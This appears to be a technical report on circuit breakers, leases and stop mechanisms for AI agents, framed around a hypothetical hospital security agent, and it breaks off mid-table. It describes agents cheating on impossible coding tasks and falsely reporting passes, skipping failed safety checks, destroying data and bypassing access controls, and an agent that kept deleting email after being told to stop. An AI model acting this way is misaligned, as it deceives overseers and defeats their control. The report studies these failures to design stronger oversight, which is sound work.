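If three layers each retry up to three times, a 30% failure rate can produce up to 2.85 times the normal load, and a 50% failure rate up to 6.6 times. In a complete outage, every layer makes all four attempts, so a single request can turn into 64. An agent can easily have three layers, since the program that calls the tool, the harness and the model may each retry.

Retries can keep a service down after the original cause has gone. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a collection of 22 such failures at 11 organisations, and retries sustained more than half of them. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes an example with language models. When one provider failed, 100 simultaneous requests moved to a backup, which never recovered. Each request the backup refused was retried every two seconds. Repeating 100 requests at that rate makes 3,000 a minute, while a free account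 with the backup provider might allow 15.

The usual remedy, which AWS recommends, is to wait longer after each failure and add a random delay so that retries don't arrive together. Retries should also stop when they can't help. *ChromaFlow* (2026), a study of an agent system, found that repeating a call to a missing file or an unavailable provider used up the budget without giving the model new evidence. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* recommends that programs stop retrying when the breaker indicates that a fault isn't temporary.

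### How much to stop

A breaker can stop one tool, one task, one agent or every agent an organisation runs. In the hospital, stopping the directory lookup causes little disruption, because the agent can still sort alerts that don't need it. Stopping work on one alert and sending it to a person causes even less, and is the right response when a file crashes the agent. Stopping the agent is appropriate when unrelated tasks fail while the tools work.

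Stopping every agent makes sense when they share a fault, such as a bad model update. Suppose a hospital group runs ten agents like this one. Each has a threshold of five and trips falsely once every ten days on average. If the failures are independent, three of the agents will trip within the same clock hour about once in 12 years. Three trips in an hour are strong evidence of a common cause, so they are a reasonable condition for stopping all ten. The cause could be an outage rather than a fault in the agents, so the rule should first require a check for whether a shared tool has failed.

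AWS's *Appendix A* treats these scopes as separate practices: switching individual capabilities on and off, containing an agent that behaves abnormally, and cutting off spending automatically. An organisation whose only stop shuts everything down will hesitate to use it.

### Lost counts and half-finished work

If the harness keeps the failure count in its own memory, a restart clears it. With a limit of five, an agent that crashes on every fourth failure and restarts automatically will never trip the breaker. Passing work to a new agent also resets the count, so ten agents can fail four times each, for a total of 40 failures, without tripping a breaker.

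AWS addresses both problems with two limits. One caps retries within a single run, and the other caps total retries across all runs, using a shared counter kept outside any one agent. A shared counter should survive restarts, and new agents should inherit it.

A stop can also leave work half done. If the breaker opens after the agent has isolated a clerk's laptop but before it has told the help desk, the clerk is cut off and the help desk doesn't know why. AWS's *Agent monitoring, management and recovery* recommends dividing work into stages and saving the result of each, so that a person can see where the agent stopped.

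A timeout creates similar doubt, because the order may have gone through even though the reply never came. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that checking the state before retrying led to substantially fewer duplicate actions. It also recommends idempotency keys, unique labels that let the receiving system recognise a repeated order and ignore it. Isolating a laptop twice is harmless, but resetting a doctor's password twice can invalidate the first new password. All of this assumes that the stop takes effect, which is uncertain for work already under way.

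### Staff who raise the threshold

After a few false trips at night, somebody will propose raising the threshold from five to ten. A half-broken agent would then run for 2,046 alerts, or five days, instead of less than four hours. The change looks harmless if the hospital considers only a completely broken agent, which would still stop after about 19 alerts, or a little over an hour.

The request can still be right. ARIN's *ACSP Suggestion 2020.16* (2020) records an anonymous user's request that ARIN, which manages internet addresses in North America, stop locking accounts after five failed logins and move closer to the US government's upper limit of 100. The user also proposed growing delays between attempts to make up for the higher number. The hospital could likewise allow a higher threshold only with a second safeguard, such as the rule of ten failures in 20. It should first look for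 the cause of the false trips, because leaving a nightly directory restart out of the count might solve the problem without changing the threshold. If agents also behave worse after repeated failures, a late stop is more dangerous than this arithmetic implies.

### Stops that outsiders can trigger

Login systems have long had a failure limit that strangers can trigger. If an account locks after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows a doctor's username can lock the doctor out. NIST's security requirements for organisations outside the US government, reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, state that most lockouts are temporary for this reason.

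NIST's current *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allow at most 100 consecutive failed attempts with one login method on an account, after which the system must disable that method. Agencies may set a lower limit. A hundred guesses at a six-digit code have a one in 10,000 chance of success, and NIST weighs that risk against the trouble of recovering an account. It also lets systems use additional techniques to make it less likely that an attacker will deliberately lock a user out. OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, from an older software security standard, gives temporary locks, growing delays and restrictions by network address as examples.

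Fingerprint and other biometric logins have two failure limits. After five failures, or ten if the system can detect fakes, the user must wait at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, which slows an attacker but still lets the owner log in. After 50 failures, or 100 with fake detection, the system disables the biometric and offers another way to log in if one is available.

An attacker can exploit a security agent's breaker in the same way. Suppose an attacker controls one finance laptop and discovers that a certain malformed file makes the agent time out. Five such files trigger five alerts, the breaker opens, and nobody is watching the other 1,999 computers at three in the morning. The attacker can repeat this after each test. Raising the threshold from five to 50 hardly helps, because it only means sending 45 more files. Thresholds control accidental trips, so the hospital needs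 other defences against deliberate ones:

- The harness counts repeated failures from one computer as a single failure, and sends those alerts to a person. A stop for the whole agent requires failures from several unrelated computers.
- Five failures caused by one laptop raise an urgent alert about that laptop. A trip of the whole breaker also counts as a possible attack until somebody has found the cause.
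- The breaker removes authority in steps. The agent first loses the power to isolate laptops but keeps sorting alerts, then works more slowly, and stops completely only if failures continue.
- Defender's own automatic isolation stays on, since it doesn't depend on the agent. A simple program sorts the waiting alerts by severity and messages the on-call person about the worst.
- Staff have written instructions for working without the agent, and practise them. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* warns against storing emergency procedures in systems that rely on the agent infrastructure.

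The first defence is imperfect because an attacker who controls several computers can spread the files among them. The third also has a drawback, since an agent that can't isolate anything can't stop a real intrusion. The hospital can reduce this risk by letting the on-call person approve isolations from a phone while the breaker is open. If nobody will answer the phone at night, the hospital should not let a run of timeouts alone shut the agent down.

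## Experiments on what agents do after they fail

Stopping an agent after repeated failures saves time and money even if its further attempts would have been harmless. It also prevents harm if repeated failure leads agents to act unsafely, but how much depends on when they start. A shutdown after five failures prevents most of the harm if agents take risks only after the fifth, but it comes too late if they start after the first.

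### Agents that skip a failed safety check

Some steps in a task exist only to make a later step safe. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) broke such steps on purpose to see whether agents would carry on without them. In their 12 tasks, an agent had to back up a file before changing it, scan a file for private data before uploading it, or check its access before querying a database. Nobody told the agents to skip these steps. An attacker could cause the same kind of failure without touching the agent, for example by using up a quota of requests that several programs share.

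Suppose the hospital later lets its agent isolate a ward laptop, but only after looking up whether it is the last one working on its ward. If the lookup fails, the agent can try again, find another way to check, leave the laptop connected, or isolate it anyway.

In a first study of seven models, the researchers aimed faults at the protective service in about a third of the runs. In 41 of these 249 runs, the agent encountered the fault and then performed the sensitive action without protection. When the researchers placed faults at random, fewer runs encountered them, and the agent went on without protection in 9 of 247. In 39 of these 50 cases, the agent still finished the user's task, so anyone who checked only the result would have seen a success.

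Many runs were unsafe without any failure, so a stop triggered by failures can't help with them. Agents skipped the protection in 84 of the 251 runs in which every service worked. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted faults it had ignored the protection from the start.

DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 runs with targeted faults. That supports an upper bound of 8% on its rate of unsafe actions, by the formula used for the hospital's pilot. But in a second study with different error messages, the same model carried on unprotected in 6 of 36 runs (17%) when the protective service reported its status as "unknown".

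### The first failure and the third

The second study covered four models and 1,296 runs. It varied the failure budget, the number of times the protective service failed before it recovered. With a budget of one, an agent that tried again would succeed. The table shows how often two of the models carried on without protection after a failure.

| Failure budget | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Qwen Plus |
|---|---|---|
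| 1 | 7 of 36 runs | 13 of 36 runs |
| 2 | 16 of 36 runs | 10 of 36 runs |
| 3 | 20 of 36 runs | 11 of 36 runs |

Repeated failure made no clear difference for Qwen Plus. All 11 of its unsafe continuations at a budget of three came after the first failure, so a breaker with a threshold of two or three would have prevented none of them. Qwen Plus encountered the failure in only 11 of the 36 runs, and it dropped the protection in all 11. In four of these it performed the sensitive action immediately, and in seven it inspected or prepared something first. With so few cases, the true share of unsafe continuations that come after a later failure could be as high as 24%, but most would still follow the first.

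DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest example of a model whose risk rose with repetition. A breaker that halted it at the third failure would have been too late to prevent about 16 of the 20 unsafe continuations. Halting it at the second failure would still have allowed about seven.

The count may have risen only because each failure gave DeepSeek V4 Pro another chance to drop the protection, with the risk no higher at the third failure than at the first. If every run met the failure, and the agent had a one-in-four chance of dropping the protection each time, the expected counts would be 9, 16 and 21, close to the 7, 16 and 20 that Ma and colleagues observed.

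Retrying was often the safe response in these tests, so a breaker that counts retries can stop an agent that is behaving well. In Kaynar's tests of fabricated answers, too, most runs with three or more retries of the same call ended in an honest report.

Clearer error messages made little difference to whether agents continued without protection. They did so in 43 of 143 runs when the service reported an explicit failure, 44 of 143 when it reported an incomplete result, and 48 of 142 when the status was unknown. In 68 runs, agents continued after a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing.

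### Blocking the action that depends on the check

Stopping the agent at its first failure would have prevented all of these cases, but it would also have halted the 29 runs in which DeepSeek V4 Pro did nothing unsafe after a failure. Ma and colleagues tested a narrower rule, in which the agent keeps running but code outside the model blocks the sensitive action until the protection is in place. In the hospital, the code would block the agent from isolating a ward laptop without a successful lookup, however many times it tried, but the agent could go on sorting alerts.

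The researchers ran four models with no defence, with the block alone, and with the block plus guidance on how to meet the missing requirement. All 97 losses of protection occurred in runs without a defence, and the 576 runs with one had none. A block that every action must pass through should prevent every loss, so this result mainly confirms that the researchers built it correctly. A hospital would still have to make sure the agent had no other way to take the same action, such as a second tool that can isolate laptops.

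The block left some legitimate work unfinished. When the protective service failed three times, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with the block alone and 21 of 33 with guidance. DeepSeek Flash completed 28 of 36 with the block alone and 35 of 35 with guidance. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed nearly everything with the block alone, so it needed little help.

The timing of the check also matters. In a separate test with scripted steps, Ma and colleagues changed or withdrew an agent's authority after it had made its plan. A version that relied on the earlier approval let through all 112 outdated actions, while one that checked again when the agent acted refused them all. This supports the six cyber agencies' advice to check authority at every request.

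A block can help an attacker who overloads the lookup, because the agent then can't isolate an infected ward laptop. The hospital could let the on-call person approve the isolation instead. This is a reasonable tradeoff because that person can phone the ward and ask about the other laptops, which is the only information the lookup would have provided.

### Cheating on impossible tasks

Another way to study failure is to give agents a task that they can't complete honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written specification. The honest response is to report the conflict. An agent can pass every test only by violating the specification, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

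Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, used this idea to test whether a history of failure makes cheating more likely. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. Five models did every task under three conditions: no pressure, repeated failure with criticism, and a threat of shutdown. In half of the 600 episodes, the instructions said that a human auditor would review every change.

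The two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, didn't cheat in any of their 240 episodes, and they pointed out the conflict in all but two. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its episodes, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Together, these three models cheated in 68% of episodes without pressure, 86% with repeated failure and 67% with the shutdown threat.

The rise from 68% to 86% is only suggestive evidence that failure encourages cheating, because Ozer and Nti made this comparison after seeing the results. Their preregistered test combined both kinds of pressure, and its result was no longer significant once they corrected for testing several hypotheses. They also supplied the history of failure themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how the risk changes after an agent's own first, second or third failed attempt.

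The 68% matters more for choosing a threshold. These models cheated in about two out of three episodes with no history of failure, so a breaker that trips only after a long run of failures would miss most of the cheating. Cheating can also reset the breaker's failure count to zero, because all the tests pass once the agent has changed its program to satisfy the faulty one.

Locking the test files would have prevented little of the cheating, because the three models edited them in only 27 of 264 cheating episodes. In the rest, they rewrote their own code to fit the bad test. Ozer and Nti suggest checking the work against tests the agent can't see. The note about an auditor cut GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating from 97% to 75%, but made almost no difference to the other two models.

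A clearer instruction worked far better. The researchers added a sentence telling agents that if a test contradicted the specification, they should follow the specification, leave the test failing and explain the conflict. They also told agents that such a report was an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models then cheated in 280 episodes, with or without a history of failure. One, Gemini 3.6 Flash, had cheated in all 120 of its earlier episodes.

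The hospital could easily adopt this instruction by telling the agent that if the ward lookup fails, leaving the laptop connected and reporting the failure counts as finishing the job. But an instruction covers only the conflicts somebody thought of, so the harness should still enforce the rule.

An agent that has cheated once is also likely to cheat again. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played a series of text games with planted ways to cheat. They often needed several games to find one, but after the first cheat they almost always cheated again. The hospital should therefore withdraw an agent's authority after one confirmed case of cheating, rather than wait for five in a row.

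### A measurement of failure inside the model

The number of failures may be a crude measure of whatever leads a model to cheat. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for a better one in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They had three models write short stories, none involving cheating, in which everyday tasks such as tuning a piano or repairing a leak went well or badly. The average difference in activations between the two kinds of story gave a measure the researchers call "task badness".

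The measure rose when a message to the model gave a higher number of failures for its fix, and levelled off at about ten failures. Changing the test duration given in the same message had no comparable effect.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues then followed the measure through 48 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B cheated on an impossible coding task and 48 in which it didn't. The measure rose over the ten turns before a cheat and barely moved in the other runs. If you picked one run of each kind at random, the cheating run would show the larger rise 77% of the time. But no fixed level of the measure marked when a run would cheat, since 73% of the runs without cheating at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated.

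The other two models showed a different pattern. In GPT-OSS-20B, the measure was high in failing runs whether or not the model cheated. In one test, researchers gave Gemma-4-31B business assignments and kept rejecting its work, while leaving a competitor's finished version in a file it could open. In most of the runs where the model copied that version, it did so after at most one rejection. The instructions were ambiguous about whether the model was allowed to open the file, so it may have misunderstood them in some of these runs.

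To test whether the internal state causes cheating, the researchers artificially reduced it. On one task, this cut Qwen's cheating rate from 97% to 39%. A stronger reduction ended the cheating, but in 13 of 20 episodes the agent then repeatedly reported that a failed test had passed. An agent altered in this way might look safer in a trial while being unable to recognise its own failures, and a breaker that relied on its reports would never trip. The researchers estimate that even the milder reduction was about ten times the size of the natural rise before a cheat, so the natural rise probably explains only part of the cheating.

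A hospital that rents a model over the internet usually can't read its activations, though the provider could. The provider would have to monitor the measure throughout the run, because in Qwen it fell after a cheat to roughly the level seen on solvable tasks, so a check at the end would show nothing unusual.

### What users of coding assistants reported

Laboratory tasks don't establish what agents do in ordinary work. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examines 16,586 reports that users posted on the public GitHub pages of 13 AI coding tools and models. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures, rating 326 of them high or critical in severity.

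Agents most often broke an explicit instruction or limit, which happened in 221 incidents. They destroyed files or data in 134 incidents and got around access controls in 100. In 86, they claimed without evidence to have done something, which Al Hasan and Biswas label "deception" without implying any intent. One incident could have several labels.

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that agents that can't finish a complex task mainly resort to unauthorised changes and deception. In one report, an agent rewrote part of a program against instructions and tried one fix after another when the program crashed. It then invented a history of changes to explain the crash. In another, an agent that was supposed to correct errors commented out the code that produced them. Both cases resemble the laboratory cheating because the agent removed the sign of failure without fixing the fault.

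These incidents show that such behaviour happens in real work, but not how often. Nobody counted the tasks that ended well, so there is no total to divide 547 by. Users also have little reason to report an agent that stops and admits it couldn't finish. The collection would look much the same whether agents made unauthorised changes after half of their failures or after one in 10,000. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they can't estimate a failure rate per task, so their claim that autonomous agents "rarely fail safely" is too strong.

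The same problem affects comparisons between tasks and tools. Bug fixing and configuration account for over 65% of the incidents, but users may ask for them more often than other tasks. Claude Code appears often partly because it is popular and has an active page for reports. Public reports also leave out most of what happens inside companies.

Only two of the 547 incidents were endless loops of failed calls, the fault that a circuit breaker catches most easily. The true share could be higher, since users may not see a loop as a safety problem and so may not report it. Still, a simple failure counter would catch few of the serious incidents that people reported.

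### Giving the agent permission to quit

An agent can also stop itself. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions to quit make agents safer. They ran 12 models through 144 scenarios in which the user's request was harmless but left out something important. For example, a user might ask the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery without making clear which Alice Smith. Language models simulated the tools and scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

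Each model worked under three sets of instructions. The baseline didn't mention quitting. The second allowed the agent to quit whenever it wanted. The third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harmful consequences, or if it lacked the information or knowledge to act safely.

Permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17, while the explicit duty to quit raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) also found that the option to stop isn't enough. Its agents could report that a task was impossible, but some acted as if missing buttons were there or announced success too early.

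The averages hide large differences between models. With the explicit duty to quit, the models changed as follows:

| Model | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness | Share of tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | +1.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | +0.97 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | +0.33 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.04 | +0.03 | 0% |

GPT-4o lost more than a quarter of its helpfulness score, and the six proprietary models lost 0.10 points on average, three times the overall average. Claude 4 Sonnet lost almost nothing despite quitting nearly three-quarters of its tasks. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest this is because agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. Claude 4 Sonnet's baseline helpfulness score of only 1.05 out of 3 supports this explanation.

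The scenarios were deliberately risky and unclear, so the drawbacks could be much greater on routine work. If the hospital's agent quit on 72% of its 400 daily alerts, staff would have to handle 288 of them. The models are also old as of October 2026. GPT-5, one of the newest in the test, started with a much higher safety score and gained less from the instruction, so current models may gain less too. Ozer and Nti provide newer evidence that permission to stop can help, although they tested contradictory instructions instead of missing information.

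### Quitting compared with an outside stop

An agent can voluntarily quit before any error has occurred, for example because a request makes no sense, but only if it recognises the problem and acts on it. A circuit breaker can stop an agent that hasn't recognised a problem, but only after it has counted enough errors. The agent's actions still need to be checked even when both safeguards are in place.

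| What happens in the hospital | Agent with a duty to quit | Stop after five failures | Check before each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alert could refer to either of two laptops | May catch it | Misses it, because there is no error | Misses it if the agent may isolate both |
| The agent repeats the same failed lookup | May not notice | Catches it | Has no action to block |
| The ward lookup fails once and the agent tries to isolate the laptop anyway | Unreliable | Misses it | Catches it |
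| The agent marks an alert as harmless without reading the log | Unreliable | Misses it | Catches it only if code confirms that the agent opened the log |

An agent may recognise a problem and still not quit. In 97% of the cheating episodes that Ozer and Nti examined, including those from two models they added later, the agent's reasoning showed that it had noticed the conflict between the test and the specification. It still went ahead, and it clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 30% of them.

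An outside rule has the clearest advantage in preventing repeated calls. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested agents built on small models and found that 31% of failed actions exactly repeated an action that had already failed in the same run. When the researchers prevented the model from writing a call that had already failed, the share fell to 8%, and the model tried different calls. The hospital's harness could likewise refuse an identical call after any error that a retry can't fix, long before the breaker's count reaches five.

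A hospital that tells its agent to quit should monitor how often the agent quits. If the share of alerts that the agent refers to staff jumps from 10% to 60%, the agent may be faulty, or an attacker may be sending confusing alerts to bury a real one. The harness should warn the on-call person but leave the agent running, because a full stop would send staff the remaining 40% of alerts as well.

Asking an agent how it would behave is a poor way to choose among these safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas, yet cheated in 86% of the impossible coding tasks. The hospital would learn more by breaking the ward lookup on purpose during the pilot, while the harness records the agent's isolation orders without carrying them out. It should make the lookup fail once in some tests and several times in others, and vary the error message. If the agent ever orders an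 isolation after a single failed lookup, lowering the breaker's threshold from five failures to three won't prevent that.

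## Stop commands that leave the agent's work running

In February 2026, an AI agent kept deleting Summer Yue's email even though she told it three times in chat to stop. Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes instructions through chat apps.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account. Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox, and to do nothing until she said so. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one meant to bin every email from before 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*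 reports that she had to kill all the processes on that machine.

The evidence is Yue's posts and screenshots. TechCrunch couldn't independently verify the incident, according to *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* (2026), poweredbyai.app's repost of the TechCrunch report. The screenshots are good evidence that the agent kept working after she told it to stop, but weaker evidence of how much it deleted, because the figure of hundreds of emails comes from the agent's own message.

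### Why a message to the model is a weak stop

Yue's first instruction, which was to wait, failed before her stop messages did. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the software compresses the earlier text in a process called compaction. Yue believes her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that her instruction was lost as a result. Her pilot never tested this because it used a small inbox, on which the agent had worked well for weeks. She isn't certain of the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had deleted the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but might have missed something.

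Compaction is less likely to explain why the stop messages failed, because she had only just sent them. According to OpenClaw's help page *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, a message sent while the agent is working usually only guides the run at the model's next step. The model reads it along with everything else and may not obey. With a software halt, code in the harness recognises the command and ends the run without involving the model.

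OpenClaw has a halt of this kind, triggered by set phrases. Version 2026.2.24-beta.1, released soon after Yue's posts, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list, though the release notes don't mention her case (OpenClaw, 2026). The help page now lists all three of her messages. Given the later additions, her messages probably reached the model as ordinary text in February.

A longer list of stop phrases is still fragile because the phrase has to be the whole message. "Stop, that's the wrong inbox" would probably go to the model as guidance. Users can avoid this by choosing a setting that makes any new message end the current run. A stop button would be even simpler for someone in a panic.

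Even the proper command doesn't stop programs that the agent left running in the background. It ends the run, clears queued messages and stops any sub-agents (helper agents that the first agent started), according to OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*. Stopping the background programs takes a separate command, which the help page tells users to ask the agent to run. A user who has just stopped an agent for disobeying would have to rely on the same agent to stop the rest of its work.

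### Payments and deletions that go ahead anyway

Developers often build agents on a framework, a ready-made harness with functions for pausing, cancelling and limiting a run. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether these functions prevent actions, as their names suggest, in LangGraph and its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

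Khan ran each test on a very small workflow made of ordinary functions, with no language model, so the outcome depended only on the framework. A line written to a log stood for a payment or some other action. Khan paused, cancelled or timed out the workflow and checked whether the line appeared when it shouldn't have. He decided beforehand what would count as a failure. The results were the same in at least three separate computing environments.

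Suppose the hospital's finance office has a second agent, which pays suppliers. A clerk notices a payment going to the wrong bank account and cancels the run. The screen confirms the cancellation, but the payment tool is running on a separate thread that the cancellation doesn't reach, and the money leaves a second later. All five Python frameworks failed in this way. LangGraph, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's kit cancelled cleanly when the tool was written so that the framework could interrupt it, but LangGraph.js failed even then.

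A timeout can mislead the clerk in a similar way. If the agent has 30 seconds to delete a folder, the framework may report a timeout while the deletion continues and finishes at 40 seconds. The clerk believes the folder is still there. If the action were a payment, the clerk might send the money again by hand. For one type of tool, OpenAI's kit avoids this problem by not allowing time limits on tools it can't interrupt.

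An action can also run twice when a paused agent resumes. Suppose one step pays a supplier $3,000 and then asks the clerk for permission to close the invoice. If the framework restarts the step from the beginning when the clerk agrees, the supplier receives another $3,000. Only the two versions of LangGraph repeated actions this way, and LangGraph's documentation describes the restart. Three other frameworks kept a record of completed work and didn't repeat it.

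Khan's most serious finding is that when an agent asks permission for one action and starts another in the same step, the framework pauses only the first. The second goes ahead while the clerk is still deciding, so a rejection comes too late to prevent it.

| Framework | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a reported timeout | Action repeats on resumption | Another action runs during an approval pause |
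|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes, on a separate thread | No | No | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes, on a separate thread | No | No | Yes |
| CrewAI | Yes, on a separate thread | No, but the error appears only after the action has finished | No result | Has no approval before an action |

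For LangGraph and Microsoft's framework, which had no time limit for a whole run, Khan set the limit in the surrounding program.

Developers can avoid the approval gap by making any action that needs approval depend on it in the workflow. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. During the pause for approval, all 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval ran, while none of the 363 actions that depended on it did. The finance office's payments should therefore always come after the approval in the workflow.

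### How often this would happen

When Khan connected four live models to LangGraph, an action ran during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, or 18%. This rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because he used three tasks that were likely to cause the problem, and his test program put the approval on one branch and the risky action on another. The risky action then ran every time a model requested it together with other calls. If an installation attaches the approval to the risky action itself, the other calls requested with it may be harmless lookups.

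On customer-service tasks that Khan didn't write, two models mostly gathered information first and made changes one at a time. But when he gave GPT-4o tasks that needed two separate changes, such as deleting something and deploying new software, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may behave differently. The risk also depends on the task. A finance agent that has to pay an invoice and email the supplier faces more risk than one that only looks up balances.

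Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures in real projects, including a LlamaIndex workflow that ran to completion after its user cancelled it. None of the reports describes an action going ahead while someone was deciding whether to approve it. Users may not notice when this happens, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that it's rare.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's fix is SoundGate, a separate program that every action must pass through before it affects anything outside the agent. The gate holds an action until a person approves or rejects it, blocks it if it is rejected, lets a repeated action through only once, and blocks everything from a cancelled run. With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 runs carried out an action during the pause. The gate added about a millisecond to each change.

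Khan tested his own gate and, as with the block that Ma and colleagues built, the zero result mainly shows that it works as designed. It is harder to ensure that nothing bypasses the gate. If the payment tool also has its own connection to the bank, the gate can't stop payments sent that way. Khan describes two ways to have the operating system block such connections, but shared files and messages between programs on the same computer need separate restrictions. The gate also can't recall a payment that the bank has already accepted.

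Sturdier workflow software solves only part of the problem. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, which records each completed step so that work can survive a crash. Payments no longer ran twice, but actions still took effect after cancellations and timeouts and during approval pauses. Cancellation worked in one case, where a tool that regularly checked in with Temporal received the cancellation and made no payment. An otherwise identical tool that didn't check in made the payment.

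### Warnings that don't lead to a halt

An agent framework may have a working halt that its own safety checks never trigger. In some designs, the model writes a plan and then reviews it for mistakes or danger. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, inspected five such designs, including the widely used LangChain and AutoGen. In all five, when the review raised a warning, the software running the plan recorded it and continued.

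Wang inserted a harmful step into agents' plans and put it back whenever an agent revised the plan. Setting the software to end the run at any warning, instead of only logging it, cut the share of successful attacks from 48.3% to 10.8% with the same reviewer. With the halt, at most 2% of attacks succeeded against the five commercial models. The other successful attacks were against open-weight models, whose warnings didn't trigger the halt.

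Wang goes further and argues that better detection is useless without a halt. The argument uses a formula in which an attack's chance of success is at least 1 − p_d × p_e, where p_d is the chance that the review flags the attack and p_e is the chance that a flag stops the run. If flags never stop a run, p_e is zero and every attack should succeed. Fewer than half did, so something missing from the formula was already defeating attacks. The measured drop still supports connecting warnings to a halt, because it doesn't depend on the formula.

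The hospital's security agent would probably gain much less from the halt. An attacker who can write directly into an agent's plan already has extensive access. Someone who hides instructions in a file name attacks through the text that tools return, and Wang found that this rarely worked even without the halt. About two of 110 such attacks succeeded without it and one of 111 with it.

The halt also wrongly stopped up to 2% of harmless tasks, which would be up to eight a day at 400 daily alerts. As with the failed ward lookup, the harness should block only the disputed action and leave the agent running. In a larger test with 200 tasks, Grok-4.3 still carried out 31.7% of the attacks with the halt switched on, because the software couldn't interpret its reviews. The harness should block a risky action when the review is unreadable, just as it would after a clear warning.

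### Permission that runs out

A stop command can't reach the agent if the network has failed or an attacker has cut the connection. A lease avoids this problem by giving the agent permission to run for only a short time, so the agent has to keep renewing it. Software outside the model halts the agent when the lease runs out, so an agent that loses contact and can't renew its lease will stop.

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) reports a test of leases on 16 agents running physics simulations. Metere works for Enclawed, the company that makes the system. Four programs called coordinators granted the leases, and at least three had to agree to each renewal. A supervisor program watched each agent, ready to freeze it if its lease expired.

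During the run, Metere killed two of the four coordinators. The remaining two couldn't renew the agents' leases, and all 16 agents froze 7.8 to 7.9 seconds later, along with the four simulations that were running. Each lease lasted ten seconds from when the agent last reported in, minus a safety margin. While all the agents were frozen, none sent a new request to its model, though one request sent earlier was completed. The agents resumed about two seconds after the coordinators restarted.

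The system is designed for supercomputers, but the test ran on a single computer, so it didn't include the delays and partial failures of a large network. The test did show that the mechanism can freeze agents and the programs they have launched. An earlier version froze the agents but missed their simulations, because the launching software had started the simulations in a separate session. The supervisor now finds and freezes every process descended from the agent.

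The right length for a lease depends on how much the agent can do before the lease expires. The hospital's security agent acts about once every 43 seconds. With a ten-second lease, it would usually take no further action after losing contact, and with a five-minute lease it would take about seven. But a shorter lease causes more false trips. If the server that renews leases takes 40 seconds to restart each night, a ten-second lease would halt the agent every time. A one-minute lease would outlast the restart and still allow only one or two actions after a real loss of contact.

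An attacker could also disable the hospital's defences by taking down that server. An expired lease, like a tripped breaker, should therefore at first remove only the agent's power to isolate laptops.

Leases don't detect bad work. In one of Metere's runs, all 16 agents held valid leases throughout, but only five reported a correct result. A person or a rule still has to decide when to stop renewing an agent's lease, and a circuit breaker could stop renewal after repeated failures.

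### Everything a stop has to reach

The NCSC published its interim advice on halting agents on 20 August 2026. It followed a government-backed assessment in July that found 19 instances of agents taking autonomous actions involving real people or organisations, according to CIR Magazine. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by restricting the agent's network access and its communication with the model. The NCSC also advises giving every agent its own identity and, where possible, credentials that expire quickly.

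Taken together with the failures that Khan and Metere found, this suggests five things that a complete stop has to reach:

| Part | What may continue if the stop misses it | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|---|
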